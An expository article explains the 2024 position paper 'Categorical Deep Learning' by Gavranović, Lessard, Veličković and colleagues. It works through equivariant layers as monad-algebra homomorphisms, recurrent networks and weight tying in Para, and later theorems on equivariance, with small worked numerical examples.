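# "Categorical Deep Learning: An Algebraic Theory of Architectures" (Gavranović, Lessard, Veličković and others, 2024)

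## What the paper proposes, and how it describes symmetry

*Categorical Deep Learning* (2024), a position paper by Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues, proposes category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things compose, as a single language for describing neural network architectures. A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, by passing it through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers, called weights, and then applies a simple nonlinear function. Before training sets the weights, designers choose the architecture, which includes how many layers there are, which numbers feed into which, and which weights have to stay equal to each other. Convolutional networks for images, recurrent networks for sequences and transformers for text are all architectures.

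Bruno Gavranović and Paul Lessard of Symbolica, an AI start-up, wrote the paper with Andrew Dudzik, Tamara von Glehn, João Araújo and Petar Veličković of Google DeepMind. Gavranović also listed the University of Edinburgh as an affiliation, and Veličković the University of Cambridge. The six posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 23 February 2024 as "Categorical Deep Learning: An Algebraic Theory of Architectures". A revision dated 6 June 2024 has the same abstract but a bolder title, "Position: Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures" (*Position*, 2024). The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published the paper under that title the same year.

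"Categorical Deep Learning" defends the position that one framework can cover all architectures, but it does not work through every one. In the body, it calls category theory "a natural candidate" for a general framework and qualifies several of its larger statements with "we expect" or "we hypothesise". It works out the cases of layers that respect a symmetry, recurrent and recursive networks, and some related constructions from automata theory. It mentions self-attention, the central operation of the transformer, only as something an earlier theory already covers.

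The paper appeared in ICML's separate track for position papers, which was introduced in 2024. The track's chair, Kiri Wagstaff (2023), in *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*, asked reviewers to look mainly for a compelling perspective that deserved more attention. Papers reporting new research without advocating a position belonged in the main track. The reviewers were therefore judging an argument, and the paper contains no experiments. A year later Dudzik (2025), in the talk *Tensor Species*, described the paper as "a category theory paper disguised as a machine learning position paper".

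### Constraints on one side, code on the other

The paper opens with a complaint about a gap between two ways of describing neural networks. Some researchers work top-down. They state a constraint that the network must satisfy, for instance that shifting an object in a photograph must not change the label, then look for layers that satisfy it. Programmers mostly work bottom-up. They write out the sequence of operations on arrays of numbers in a package such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, and the package computes the derivatives needed for training.

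Gavranović and colleagues think both approaches have had plenty of attention separately. A constraint is an equation that someone has to solve before there is any code to run. People have solved some of these equations and built the solutions into libraries. PyG, DGL and Jraph handle networks on graphs, where the order of the nodes must not matter, and e3nn handles rotations, reflections and translations in three-dimensional space. If nobody knows how to solve the equation, the top-down approach produces no code.

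"Categorical Deep Learning" argues that, for all but the simplest programs, it is also a substantial challenge to go the other way and work out from the code alone whether some general property holds. PyTorch or JAX can check that the arrays in a program have compatible shapes, but a program that scrambles the pixels of an image can pass that check. The paper argues that a framework for all of deep learning has to join the two sides in one theory, that the concepts for joining them should come from computer science, and that the theory must generalise both group theory (the mathematics of symmetry) and functional programming (the style in which programs are compositions of functions).

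### What geometric deep learning achieves

The top-down theory they build on is geometric deep learning, whose founding text is *Geometric Deep Learning* (Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues, 2021). Veličković co-wrote both works, so the criticism comes partly from someone who helped develop the theory. Bronstein and colleagues complained of a "veritable zoo" of architectures with few unifying principles, and compared it to the state of geometry in the nineteenth century, when there were several incompatible geometries. Felix Klein brought order to them in 1872 by classifying each geometry by the transformations that leave its properties unchanged, and Bronstein and colleagues proposed to do the same for neural networks.

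The main tool is the group. A group is a collection of transformations in which any two can follow one another to give a third, one of them (the identity) does nothing, and each has an inverse that undoes it. Rotations of a sphere form a group, and so do the reorderings of a list. A function f is invariant under a group if transforming the input leaves the output alone, and equivariant if transforming the input transforms the output in the matching way:

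f(g·x) = g·f(x), for every transformation g and every input x.

Image classification requires invariance, since a cat is still a cat if it moves from the left of a photograph to the right. Marking which pixels belong to the cat requires equivariance, because the marked region has to move with the cat.

Such constraints help because learning an arbitrary function of many variables requires an impossibly large amount of data. If all we know about a function is that small changes in input cause small changes in output, the number of examples needed to learn it grows exponentially with the number of input variables, and even a small colour image has thousands. Symmetry reduces the set of functions that training has to search. *Equivariant non-linear maps for neural networks on homogeneous spaces* (2025) cites findings that equivariance speeds up training and improves general performance.

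Geometric deep learning covers many architectures. Taking translations of a grid as the symmetry group gives convolutional layers, and taking reorderings of a graph's nodes gives graph neural networks. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) presents every successful modern architecture as one recipe applied to different domains and symmetries. It treats the transformer as the case where the graph connects every node to every other.

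### Why groups leave most algorithms out

Every transformation in a group has an inverse, so none of them can lose information. Ordinary computation often loses information. For example, a route-finding program that has found two routes to a junction, 3 km and 7 km long, keeps only the shorter length, and the longer one cannot be recovered from it. *Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020) notes that image crops cannot form a group, because cropping discards pixels.

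In an April 2024 talk on *Categorical Deep Learning*, Gavranović called this the "major flaw" of the geometric approach. His list of what it cannot handle includes recursion; an automaton's transitions from one state to the next; the aggregation step in dynamic programming (the method behind many route-finders); and programs that read from or write to an external memory. A graph network that respects every relabelling of the junctions can still learn to find routes, but its symmetry group has nothing to do with the steps of the route-finding algorithm, so the theory gives a designer no way to build those steps into the architecture.

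Other researchers had already gone beyond groups, some of them using category theory. The survey *Category Theory in Machine Learning* (2021) describes natural graph networks, whose layers can apply different transformations to different graphs as long as the transformations are compatible with how the graphs are represented. Gavranović and colleagues cite that work and note that their own definition of equivariance coincides with it in one special case. They add a more general definition, in which the symmetry group is one of many possible settings.

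### The group-action monad

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. When one arrow ends where another starts, the two compose into a single arrow. When three or more arrows compose, the way they are grouped does not affect the result. Every object has an identity arrow, and composing another arrow with it leaves that arrow unchanged. The standard example is Set, whose objects are sets and whose arrows are functions.

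A functor maps one category to another, taking objects to objects and arrows to arrows while preserving identities and composition. A functor from a category to itself is called an endofunctor. The endofunctor used here is G × − on Set, where G is a group and the dash marks an empty slot. It sends a set X to G × X, the set of all pairs (g, x) with g in G and x in X. It sends a function f from X to Y to the function that takes (g, x) to (g, f(x)). One can think of (g, x) as a piece of data x paired with a transformation g that has not yet been applied to it.

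The running example is the smallest nontrivial group, G. It has two members, "stay" and "swap", and swapping twice is the same as staying. Let X be the set of two-pixel images, written as pairs of numbers such as (1, 3). Then (swap, (1, 3)) is an element of G × X. It is different from (3, 1), the image produced by applying the swap.

A natural transformation converts the results of one functor into the results of another, by a rule that works uniformly for every object. Uniformly means that it makes no difference whether one applies an ordinary function before or after the conversion. A monad is an endofunctor with two such rules. For G × − they are:

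- the unit, η, which takes x to (e, x), where e is the identity of the group. It pins on the instruction "stay".
- the multiplication, μ, which takes (g, (h, x)) to (gh, x). It merges two pinned instructions into one, where gh means "first h, then g".

The unit passes the uniformity test because the result is (e, f(x)) whether we apply f to the data before or after attaching "stay".

The two rules must also obey laws. *NeSyCat Torch* (2026), a paper on combining neural networks with logic, writes them for an endofunctor T as μ ∘ ηT = id = μ ∘ Tη and μ ∘ Tμ = μ ∘ μT. In the running case, the first law means that adding an extra "stay", outside or inside the existing instruction, and then merging changes nothing, because eg = g = ge. The second means that when three instructions are waiting, merging either neighbouring pair first gives the same result, because (gh)k = g(hk).

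That check doesn't use inverses, so it also works for any monoid, which is a collection of operations with an identity and an associative way of combining them. Because these operations don't need inverses, they can destroy information. Gavranović named the ability to include such operations as one of the gains from the change of language.

### From algebras to equivariant maps

An algebra for G × − specifies how to carry out these instructions. It consists of a set A and a function a from G × A to A, which takes an instruction paired with an element of A and applies it, so that a(swap, (1, 3)) = (3, 1). The function must satisfy two laws. Carrying out "stay" must leave x unchanged, and carrying out h and then g must give the same result as carrying out gh. A function that carried out "swap" by turning (x₁, x₂) into (x₂, 0) would break the second law, because two swaps would give (0, 0) instead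 of the original image. If we write g·x for a(g, x), the laws are e·x = x and g·(h·x) = (gh)·x, which is the textbook definition of a group acting on a set.

A homomorphism is a function between two algebras that respects their operations. Let (A, a) and (B, b) be algebras for G × −, and let f be a function from A to B. The definition asks that both routes through this square give the same answer:

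```
  G × A  --- G × f --->  G × B
    |                      |
    a                      b
    |                      |
    v                      v
    A   ------ f ------>   B
```

Both routes through the square start at the top left with a pair (g, x). Going down first applies g to x, which gives g·x, and going right then gives f(g·x). Going right first applies f to x and leaves g unchanged, which gives (g, f(x)), and going down then gives g·f(x). The routes agree for every starting pair exactly when f(g·x) = g·f(x) for all g and x, which is the definition of equivariance. The homomorphisms of these algebras are therefore exactly the equivariant maps. Invariance is the special case in which the group leaves every element of B unchanged, so the equation becomes f(g·x) = f(x).

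This restates a known condition in different notation and proves no new theorem. Gavranović told his audience that it was "in many ways, a trivial step". The value of the restatement depends on replacing G × − with another monad, or with a plain endofunctor without the two extra rules. The square then has the same shape but gives a new constraint.

### Two pixels

To get from the equation to a layer, one has to say what kind of function f may be. Gavranović and colleagues take the usual choice, linear maps between vector spaces, which one can write as matrices. Their smallest example has two pixels and the swap. Let the weight matrix W have rows (w₁, w₂) and (w₃, w₄), so that it takes the image (x₁, x₂) to

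(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, w₃x₁ + w₄x₂).

Swapping the pixels before the layer gives (w₁x₂ + w₂x₁, w₃x₂ + w₄x₁). Swapping them after it gives (w₃x₁ + w₄x₂, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). Equivariance requires the two results to be equal for every image, so the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ must match, which means w₃ = w₂ and w₄ = w₁. The matrix therefore has rows (w₁, w₂) and (w₂, w₁), with two free weights instead of four.

With numbers, take one matrix with rows (2, 5) and (5, 2), which fits the pattern, and another with rows (2, 5) and (4, 1), which does not:

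| Input | Rows (2, 5) and (5, 2) | Rows (2, 5) and (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (17, 11) | (17, 7) |
| (3, 1) | (11, 17) | (11, 13) |

Swapping the input swaps the output in the middle column but not in the right column, where the output should change from (17, 7) to (7, 17) but becomes (11, 13). Using the same weight in several places is called weight tying, and here it follows from the symmetry, so the designer doesn't have to choose it separately. The layer with tied weights stays equivariant whatever values training gives w₁ and w₂.

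The paper repeats the calculation for invariance, with a small mistake. Requiring the output to stay the same when the input pixels are swapped forces w₁ = w₂ and w₃ = w₄. The paper adds that both output pixels will then have the same value, which does not follow. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (5, 5) takes both (1, 3) and (3, 1) to (8, 20), so the swap leaves the output unchanged, but its two pixels differ. The rest of the argument does not depend on this claim.

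### Longer grids, and operations that erase

For a row of more than two pixels, the swap becomes a shift by one place, and the last pixel moves to the front. Equivariance then requires the weight from input pixel j to output pixel i to equal the weight from j + 1 to i + 1. Each row of the matrix is therefore the row above it shifted one place to the right. With three pixels and a first row of (2, 5, 1), the other rows must be (1, 2, 5) and (5, 1, 2). This matrix takes (1, 3, 0) to (17, 7, 8), and it takes the shifted input (0, 1, 3) to (8, 17, 7), which is the shifted output.

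Such matrices are circulant. Multiplying by one means sliding a single short list of weights, the filter, along the row and taking a weighted sum at each position. This operation is convolution. Bronstein and colleagues point out that a matrix commutes with the shift if and only if it is circulant, so one can define convolution as the linear operation that respects translation.

Symmetry alone does not quite produce the convolutional networks used in practice, though. For a row of 1,000 pixels, it reduces a million weights to 1,000, but the filter is still as long as the image, while most filters in use are only a few pixels wide. Geometric deep learning gets these short filters from a further assumption, scale separation, which lets each output of a layer depend only on nearby inputs. Gavranović and colleagues cover the longer grids in a short remark that omits this assumption, and the homomorphism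 square does not imply it.

In an appendix, the paper uses the square to describe three more known architectures. The first is graph networks, where the group consists of the reorderings of n nodes. The input algebra contains the nodes' features and the table of connections, while the output algebra contains only the features, so the layer maps between two different algebras. The other two are networks for data on a sphere, where the group consists of rotations, and networks for data defined on the group itself. All three examples recover constraints derived in earlier papers.

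If we replace the swap with "erase", which sets the right-hand pixel to zero, we get an example without inverses. Erasing twice is the same as erasing once, so "stay" and "erase" form a monoid, but no group contains them because erasing can't be undone. The square still makes sense, and now means that erasing before the layer gives the same result as erasing after it. Working through the coefficients as before gives w₂ = 0 and w₃ = 0. So erasing restricts the architecture, as the swap did, and each output pixel can depend only on the input pixel in the same position.

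These results all concern single linear layers, but real networks put nonlinear functions between them. Gavranović and colleagues count this among the main limits of geometric deep learning, which usually does not explain why one nonlinear function works better than another. Group theory can still handle nonlinear layers. *Equivariant non-linear maps for neural networks on homogeneous spaces* develops a theory of nonlinear equivariant layers using groups and fibre bundles, a tool from geometry. Gavranović and colleagues instead move from plain functions to functions with explicit parameters, in a setting they call Para, where they can also describe recurrent networks.

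## How the paper derives recurrent networks and shared weights

The homomorphism square from the two-pixel example still makes sense without a group. *Position* keeps the square and replaces G × − with endofunctors that computer scientists use to describe data. The main one is 1 + A × −, where A is a set of possible list entries, such as the real numbers. It takes a set X to the set 1 + A × X. Here 1 is a set with one element, written •, and the plus sign means that each element of 1 + A × X is either •, which can be read as "nothing", or a pair (a, x) with a in A and x in X.

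A plain endofunctor has no rules for inserting or merging, so its algebras don't have to satisfy any laws. An algebra for 1 + A × − is a set X with any function from 1 + A × X to X. The function sends • to a starting element r₀ of X and each pair (a, x) to an element r₁(a, x) of X.

The lists with entries in A form one such algebra. Its starting element is the empty list, Nil, and its second part is Cons, which adds an entry to the front of a list. For example, Cons(3, [1, 2]) = [3, 1, 2]. The real numbers form another if we choose, say, r₀ = 0 and r₁(a, s) = a + 0.5s.

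### Folds

For these algebras, the square asks that a function f from lists to X satisfy two equations:

f(Nil) = r₀

f(Cons(h, t)) = r₁(h, f(t))

Here h is the first entry of the list and t is the rest. The first equation gives the value of f on the empty list, and the second then gives its value on every list of length one, then length two, and so on. So for each choice of r₀ and r₁ there is exactly one homomorphism from the algebra of lists, which is why mathematicians call that algebra initial. Programmers call the homomorphism a fold.

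With the step a + 0.5s and the starting value 0, the fold of [3, 1, 2] goes as follows:

f([2]) = 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 2

f([1, 2]) = 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2

f([3, 1, 2]) = 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4

The calculation starts from the end of the list because the value at each entry depends on the value of everything after it.

The second equation resembles the equivariance condition f(g·x) = g·f(x). "Attach 3" is an operation on lists, and "replace s by 3 + 0.5s" is the matching operation on numbers. Applying the first before f gives the same result as applying the second after f. *Position* therefore presents the fold equations as a generalisation of equivariance. It calls them more general because attaching an entry changes the list, but this reason is weak, since swapping two pixels also changes the image. A better reason is that every group operation has an inverse defined on all inputs. Attaching 3 has no such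 inverse, because no list becomes the empty list, Nil, when 3 is attached to it.

Lists require only a small generalisation, from groups to monoids. Attaching one string of entries after another is associative, so these operations form a monoid, and the group-action monad already had a version for monoids. A fold over lists is an equivariant map for this monoid that also sends Nil to r₀. Trees require a larger generalisation because joining two trees takes two inputs, while each of a monoid's operations takes one.

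### Why the step has to stay the same

Suppose we give each position its own weight, keeping 0.5 when one entry follows but using 0.25 when two follow. The lists [2] and [1, 2] still both have the value 2. Attaching 3 to the first gives 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, and attaching 3 to the second gives 3 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5. For the fold equation to hold, r₁(3, 2) would have to equal both 4 and 3.5. No step function can do that, so this rule is not a fold into the real numbers.

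The constraint depends on what the state can hold. If the state also contains a count of the entries processed so far, a single step can use a different weight for each count, and the function becomes a fold followed by reading off one part of the result. If the state can hold the whole list, any function on lists can arise this way. The equations therefore restrict the architecture only once the designer has chosen the set of states.

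### Para: functions with explicit parameters

The weight in this example was fixed at 0.5, but training has to be able to change it. In a plain function, a weight is no different from any other constant. Para keeps the weights separate from the input, and its functions need not be linear.

Para has the same objects as Set, but an arrow from A to B is a pair (P, f), where P is a set of parameter values and f is a function from P × A to B. To compose (P, f) from A to B with (Q, g) from B to C, we keep both sets of parameters. The result is (Q × P, h), where

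h(q, p, a) = g(q, f(p, a)).

For example, if f and g both multiply their input by a weight, then h(q, p, a) = qpa. The two weights are independent even though the layers have the same form. With p = 2 and q = 5, the input 3 becomes 30.

Para is a 2-category, which means that it also has arrows between arrows, here changes of parameters. An arrow from (P, f) to (P′, f′) is a function r from P′ to P for which f′(p′, a) = f(r(p′), a), so f′ is f with its parameters supplied by r. Weight tying is the change of parameters given by the copy map Δ, which takes p to (p, p). Applying it to the two multiplying layers replaces qpa with p²a and leaves one weight to train.

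The idea of tying weights by copying parameters is older than the position paper. *Backprop as Functor* (2017) described it in Para, using a copying structure called a comonoid. Gavranović's doctoral thesis, *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* (2024), defines weight tying as a change of parameters by the copy map. It uses the same definition for batching, where several examples pass through copies of one network, and for generative adversarial networks, where a single discriminator is applied to both real and generated samples. The position paper adds a link between copying and algebras.

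### Recurrent cells and their unrolling

To use 1 + A × − inside Para, we need to say what it does to a function with parameters. Given f from P × X to Y, the new function takes (p, •) to • and (p, (a, x)) to (a, f(p, x)). An algebra is then a set S with a function from P × (1 + A × S) to S, and this function again has two parts:

- a function from P to S, which supplies the initial state;
- a function from P × A × S to S, which takes the parameters, an input and the current state, and returns the next state.

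The second part is the cell of a recurrent neural network (RNN), and S is the set of its hidden states. A common nonlinear choice for the cell is tanh(ua + vs + b), where the parameters are (u, v, b) and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The cell a + ws with initial state 0 is easier to calculate by hand, and it replaces the 0.5 of the earlier example with a trainable weight w.

So far we have one cell. The network that reads a whole list is a homomorphism in Para from the algebra of lists to the cell's algebra. Its function f has to take a parameter as well as a list, and for our cell f(w, [3, 1, 2]) = 3 + w(1 + 2w), which is 4 when w = 0.5. The square once more offers two routes from the entry 3 and the tail [1, 2]:

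| Route | Result | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attach 3 to the tail, then apply f | 3 + w(1 + 2w) | w |
| Apply f to the tail, then apply the cell | 3 + q(1 + 2p) | p and q |

These two routes cannot be equal as arrows in Para, because one has a single parameter, w, and the other has two, p and q. They agree once the copy map sets both p and q equal to w. Category theorists call a square lax when its two routes are related by a specified arrow between arrows and need not be equal. Here that arrow is the copy map. Repeating the argument along the list gives every step of the network the same weights, as in an ordinary RNN.

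### Trees and machines

The same method gives other networks for other endofunctors. For A + (−)², the algebra of interest is the set of binary trees, where a tree is either a leaf with a label from A or a node that joins two smaller trees. Folding over a tree turns each leaf into a state, then combines states in pairs until one is left. In Para this gives a recursive neural network, which shares one set of parameters across all leaves and nodes. Researchers have applied this architecture to the grammatical structure of sentences.

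When the paper writes out this cell in Example I.2, it wrongly expands P × (A + S²) as P + P × A × S². The correct expansion is P × A + P × S². The printed version would give every leaf the same state whatever its label, and would require a label at every node. It fits a different endofunctor, 1 + A × (−)², which describes trees with labels on the nodes. The paper uses the correct expansion when it later unrolls the network in Example J.3, so the error has no lasting effect.

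The paper uses coalgebras for processes that keep producing output. In a coalgebra, the arrow points from A to F(A). A coalgebra for O × − takes a state and returns an output from O and a next state. Suppose the state is a number x, the output is 2x and the next state is 0.5x. If the state starts at 1, the outputs are 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. The two weights, 2 and 0.5, determine the infinite sequence from that starting state.

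A Mealy machine, a standard model of computation from the 1950s, also reads an input at each step. Its coalgebra maps each state to a function that takes an input and returns an output and a next state. Adding parameters gives a function from P × S × I to O × S, which is a full RNN. Suppose the machine starts at state 0, and for input a and state s it outputs a + 0.5s and uses that as its next state. The inputs 3, 1, 2 then give 3, 2.5 and 3.25. The last number differs from the fold's 4 because the machine reads from the front. *Categorical Deep Learning* suggests viewing RNNs as Mealy machines whose behaviour training can adjust.

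| Endofunctor | Data or process | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + A × − | List | RNN that reduces a sequence to one state |
| A + (−)² | Binary tree | Recursive network |
| O × − | Endless stream | RNN that generates a sequence |
| I → O × − | Mealy machine | Full RNN |
| O × (I → −) | Moore machine | RNN whose output ignores the current input |

Coalgebras can also describe symmetry. In *Coalgebras for categorical deep learning*, Mašulović (2026) writes a group action as a map from each element to the table of its transformed versions, and bases later theorems on that form. In the survey *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning*, Crescenzi (2024), a mathematics student, considers the treatment of recurrent and recursive networks to be the most significant new contribution of *Categorical Deep Learning*.

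### Does the sharing have to be copying?

The square for the unrolled RNN does not by itself force weight tying in Para. The paper chose the copy map and checked that it closes the square, but other maps can close it too. For example, a parameter could be an infinite sequence of weights, with the cell using only the first weight in the sequence it receives. Instead of copying, a map can give the whole sequence to the cell and pass the sequence without its first weight to the rest of the list. The square still closes, but the network has a separate weight at each position. If the sequence starts 0.25, 0.5, the list [3, 1, 2] gives 3 + 0.25 × (1 + 0.5 × 2) = 3.5.

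Theorem G.10, the paper's general result about weight sharing, uses monads, which obey laws that plain endofunctors lack. Here the monad is the free monad on 1 + A × −, whose elements are lists that end either in the usual way or in a state from which the computation can continue. An algebra for this monad can process any number of entries at once. In an ordinary category, it obeys two laws: processing no entries leaves the state unchanged, and processing the entries in two batches gives the same result as processing them in one.

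In Para the two sides of each law have different numbers of parameters:

- Leaving the state alone needs no parameters, while the algebra always comes with P. Relating the two takes a map from P to the one-element set, which deletes the parameters.
- Two batches need two sets of parameters and one batch needs one. Relating them takes a map from P to P × P.

A lax algebra replaces the exact equalities with these two maps, which must satisfy their own consistency conditions. Theorem G.10 states that these conditions make P a comonoid. This means that if we duplicate the parameters and delete either copy, we get back the original, and if we duplicate twice, it does not matter which of the first two copies we duplicate again. The proof identifies the two maps but omits the check of the comonoid laws, which the paper calls tedious but straightforward.

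For ordinary sets, only ordinary copying satisfies these laws. If the duplicating map takes p to (u, v), deleting either entry must leave p, so u and v both equal p. The sequence of weights doesn't satisfy the laws, because deleting the whole sequence leaves the shortened one. The same argument works for smooth functions between spaces of real numbers, the usual setting for neural networks. So the theorem explains why the parameters of a lax algebra have to be copied, but in these settings it gives designers no new way to share weights.

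The theorem also covers other ways of combining parameters. For example, if we combine vector spaces by the tensor product, a two-dimensional space has several comonoid structures. One of them might give a new form of weight sharing, but the paper does not construct a network that uses one.

### From the cell to the whole network

The theorem applies to algebras for monads, while the paper's unrolled networks use algebras for endofunctors. In ordinary categories, a construction Max Kelly published in 1980 connects the two. Under mild conditions, the algebras for an endofunctor correspond exactly to the algebras for its free monad, so specifying one step is equivalent to specifying how to process a whole list.

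Conjecture G.12 is that the same correspondence holds for lax algebras in Para. If it is true, every cell generates a network whose parameters satisfy the copying and deleting laws, and every such network comes from a cell. The correspondence would also match homomorphisms between cells with homomorphisms between networks. Designers could then work with the cell alone, and the copying in the unrolled network would follow from a general theorem.

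The paper's main text states without qualification that recurrent, recursive and similar models are "lax algebras for free parametric monads generated by parametric endofunctors", but the paper doesn't prove this general correspondence. Its appendix unrolls each of the five kinds of cell separately, and these examples don't depend on the general claim. In his thesis, dated a month after the paper first appeared, Gavranović still presented the categorical account of recursive networks as a set of hypotheses. He suggested that trees in Para are only "quasi-initial", a weaker property than having exactly one homomorphism to each algebra.

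### How much of "all architectures" the paper covers

According to a footnote in *Position*, the paper's title claims an algebraic "theory of all architectures", not an "algebraic theory" in the technical sense used in category theory. Crescenzi considers the early results promising but thinks the field is too young to tell whether they will support that claim.

The transformer is the most important missing case. Self-attention respects reorderings of its inputs, but so do many other operations, such as summing them, so the symmetry that geometric deep learning relies on does not single it out. A full transformer also has residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and normalisation steps, which keep the numbers on a similar scale. The paper derives none of these. In his thesis, Gavranović writes attention as an arrow and notes that it has no parameters of its own, since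 the learning happens in the layer before it, but he says "very little is known" about what transformers mean in categorical terms.

Even for recurrent networks, the derivation specifies how the cell is connected across steps but not what it computes. Any function from P × A × S to S qualifies as a cell, including one that ignores its input. The long short-term memory network, a widely used RNN, has gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each step. It fits the definition, but the theory doesn't derive its gates or explain why they help.

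Para also allows any nonlinear function and doesn't determine which one to use. "Categorical Deep Learning" says that its framework should eventually lead to a theory that treats nonlinearities properly, because the framework can describe blocks of several layers. This is a hope, and Gavranović lists the meaning of these functions among the open questions in his thesis.

The derivations also don't cover how training finds good weights or whether a trained network will work on new data. Earlier categorical work describes gradient-based training, and Crescenzi argues that it could be applied to the networks derived here. A shared cell trained this way can still learn the wrong function.

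The paper's closing section presents the framework as a research programme. According to *Position*, the framework's results depend on choosing the right category, much as results in geometric deep learning depend on choosing the right symmetry group. The paper suggests that one possible result is networks that can learn only well-typed programs, in which every operation receives the type of data it is defined for.

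This is a fair defence of an unfinished theory, and the comparison with symmetry groups also gives a way to judge the theory. A designer who chooses translations can calculate that a linear layer must be a convolution, and one who chooses lists can calculate that the same step must apply at every entry. In both cases the choice leads to a constraint that the designer did not put in by hand. For the transformer, the paper does not specify which category or monad to choose, and Gavranović's thesis leaves open whether any version of the architecture has a comparable characterisation.

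## What later proofs, software and experiments show

The three later theorems closest to the paper all concern equivariance. They address whether networks with a built-in constraint can still approximate every function that satisfies it, and whether a network that respects a symmetry as a whole must also respect it in each layer. None of them covers recurrent networks, settles Conjecture G.12, or extends Theorem G.10, the result about copied weights.

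### Making an ordinary network equivariant

Mašulović credits *Categorical Deep Learning* with the main motivation for a theory of equivariance based on coalgebras. One of the theory's two main results, on representability, connects data, which often start as a plain set, to layers, which work on vectors. Suppose a nonconstant functor V turns sets into vector spaces, so that it doesn't treat all sets alike, and an endofunctor F on sets describes how the data behave. Then there is an endofunctor E on vector spaces and a functor that turns every F-coalgebra into an E-coalgebra. The result guarantees only that the new functor isn't constant either, so it could still merge data that a designer wants to keep apart. A further proposition gives an explicit structure-preserving map from the data into the vectors, but only if the designer supplies compatible rules for converting between F and E.

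The other result is a universal approximation theorem. The classical version states that a network with one hidden layer, if it is wide enough, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed set of inputs as closely as we like. The nonlinear function in the hidden layer must be continuous and must not be a polynomial. This network may break a symmetry that the target function respects. For a finite group G, the standard repair is to average over the group:

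f̂(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹·f(g·x), summing over all g in G.

The matrix with rows (2, 5) and (4, 1), which failed the swap test earlier, sends (1, 3) to (17, 7). Swapping the input, applying the matrix and swapping back gives (13, 11). The average of the two outputs is (15, 9). The averaged layer has rows (1.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 1.5), which fit the equivariant pattern.

Mašulović generalises the average to γ ∘ E(f) ∘ α, where α lists the transformed versions of the input, E(f) applies f to each of them, and γ combines the results. The theorem assumes that α and the corresponding map on the outputs are linear, that a suitable linear γ exists, and that E preserves sums and scalar multiples of functions. Under these conditions, equivariant networks with one hidden layer can approximate every continuous equivariant map on any compact set that the operations map into itself.

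This also works beyond groups. The "erase" operation sets the right-hand pixel to zero. Let u be the layer's result on the original image and v its result on the erased one. A valid γ returns (v₁, u₂ − v₂). For the same matrix and the input (1, 3), u is (17, 7) and v is (2, 4), so γ returns (2, 3). The repaired layer takes (x₁, x₂) to (2x₁, x₂), so each output depends only on its own pixel, as the earlier calculation required.

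The condition on E rules out the paper's recurrent examples, though. The stream endofunctor O × − applies f to the state and leaves the output o unchanged, so doubling f does not double the pair (o, f(s)). Mealy and Moore machines fail the condition for the same reason. The proof relies on the theory of coalgebras, which computer scientists had developed by 2000, and on a known averaging argument for finite groups. It does not use Para. Mašulović could have proved the theorem without the 2024 paper, which supplied the motivation and the link between equivariant maps and homomorphisms.

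### From the whole network to its layers

The position paper's calculations impose a symmetry on one layer at a time. If every layer respects the symmetry, the whole network does too, and is called equivariant. But a network might also be equivariant if its layers break the symmetry in ways that cancel out. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* that, under certain assumptions, this cannot happen, provided that the symmetry may act differently on each hidden layer.

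For example, the network tanh(2x₁ + 5x₂) + tanh(5x₁ + 2x₂) gives the same output when we swap the pixels x₁ and x₂. The swap exchanges the two hidden values, so the symmetry acts on the hidden layer by reordering its neurons.

The main assumption is identifiability, which roughly means that two settings of the weights compute the same function only if they differ by a symmetry of the hidden layers, such as reordering neurons or, for tanh, flipping a sign that the next layer flips back. The weights may satisfy this after we discard inactive or duplicate neurons. The first and last layers must also be able to absorb the input and output transformations into their weights.

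The result follows fairly directly from these assumptions. Transforming the input of an equivariant network by g and undoing the transformation at the output leaves the function unchanged. Absorbing both steps into the weights gives a second set of weights for the same function. Identifiability then implies that, for each g, exactly one change of the hidden layers relates the two sets of weights. These changes are the hidden group actions.

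Mathematicians have proved identifiability for fully connected networks with tanh, sigmoid and certain polynomial activation functions. The question is still open for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and is very common in practice. The proof does not apply to Deep Sets or equivariant graph networks, whose layers can't absorb arbitrary linear transformations.

Shahverdi and colleagues write that they adopt the formalism of categorical deep learning "at least partially". In a remark, they identify a network with a sequence of arrows in the category of parametric functions. But their definitions use only sets, functions and groups, and the category is older than the position paper. Their theorem does not require monads. Its proof uses the inverse g⁻¹, so the argument does not cover non-invertible operations such as "erase".

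Other researchers have also taken up Para. *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* (2025) combines it with Lawvere theories, which encode operations and their laws, to build architectures from logical theories. *From categorized neural architectures to subexponential proof theory* (2026) works in the opposite direction, from families of architectures to a logic, and cites the position paper as background.

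### A rival without monads

Maruyama (2025), in *Categorical Equivariant Deep Learning*, also extends equivariance beyond groups, but the reference list does not include the position paper. Where Gavranović and colleagues put the operations into a monad, Maruyama makes them the arrows of a category C. The data form a functor X that assigns a space of features X(a) to each object a and turns each arrow w from a to c into a map from X(c) to X(a). A network from X to Y has one function Φ for each object, and these functions must satisfy

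Y(w) ∘ Φ_c = Φ_a ∘ X(w).

This condition is naturality, the uniformity test from the definition of a monad. If C has one object and its arrows form a group, naturality reduces to ordinary equivariance.

With several objects, we can express constraints between different kinds of data. Suppose one object stands for images with four pixels, another for images with two, and the arrow between them averages each pair of neighbouring pixels, turning (1, 3, 4, 6) into (2, 5). Doubling every pixel satisfies naturality, because doubling and then averaging gives (4, 10), the same as averaging and then doubling. Squaring every pixel of the larger image cannot satisfy it, whatever function we choose for the smaller one, because the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 2) both average to 2, but their squares average to 5 and 4.

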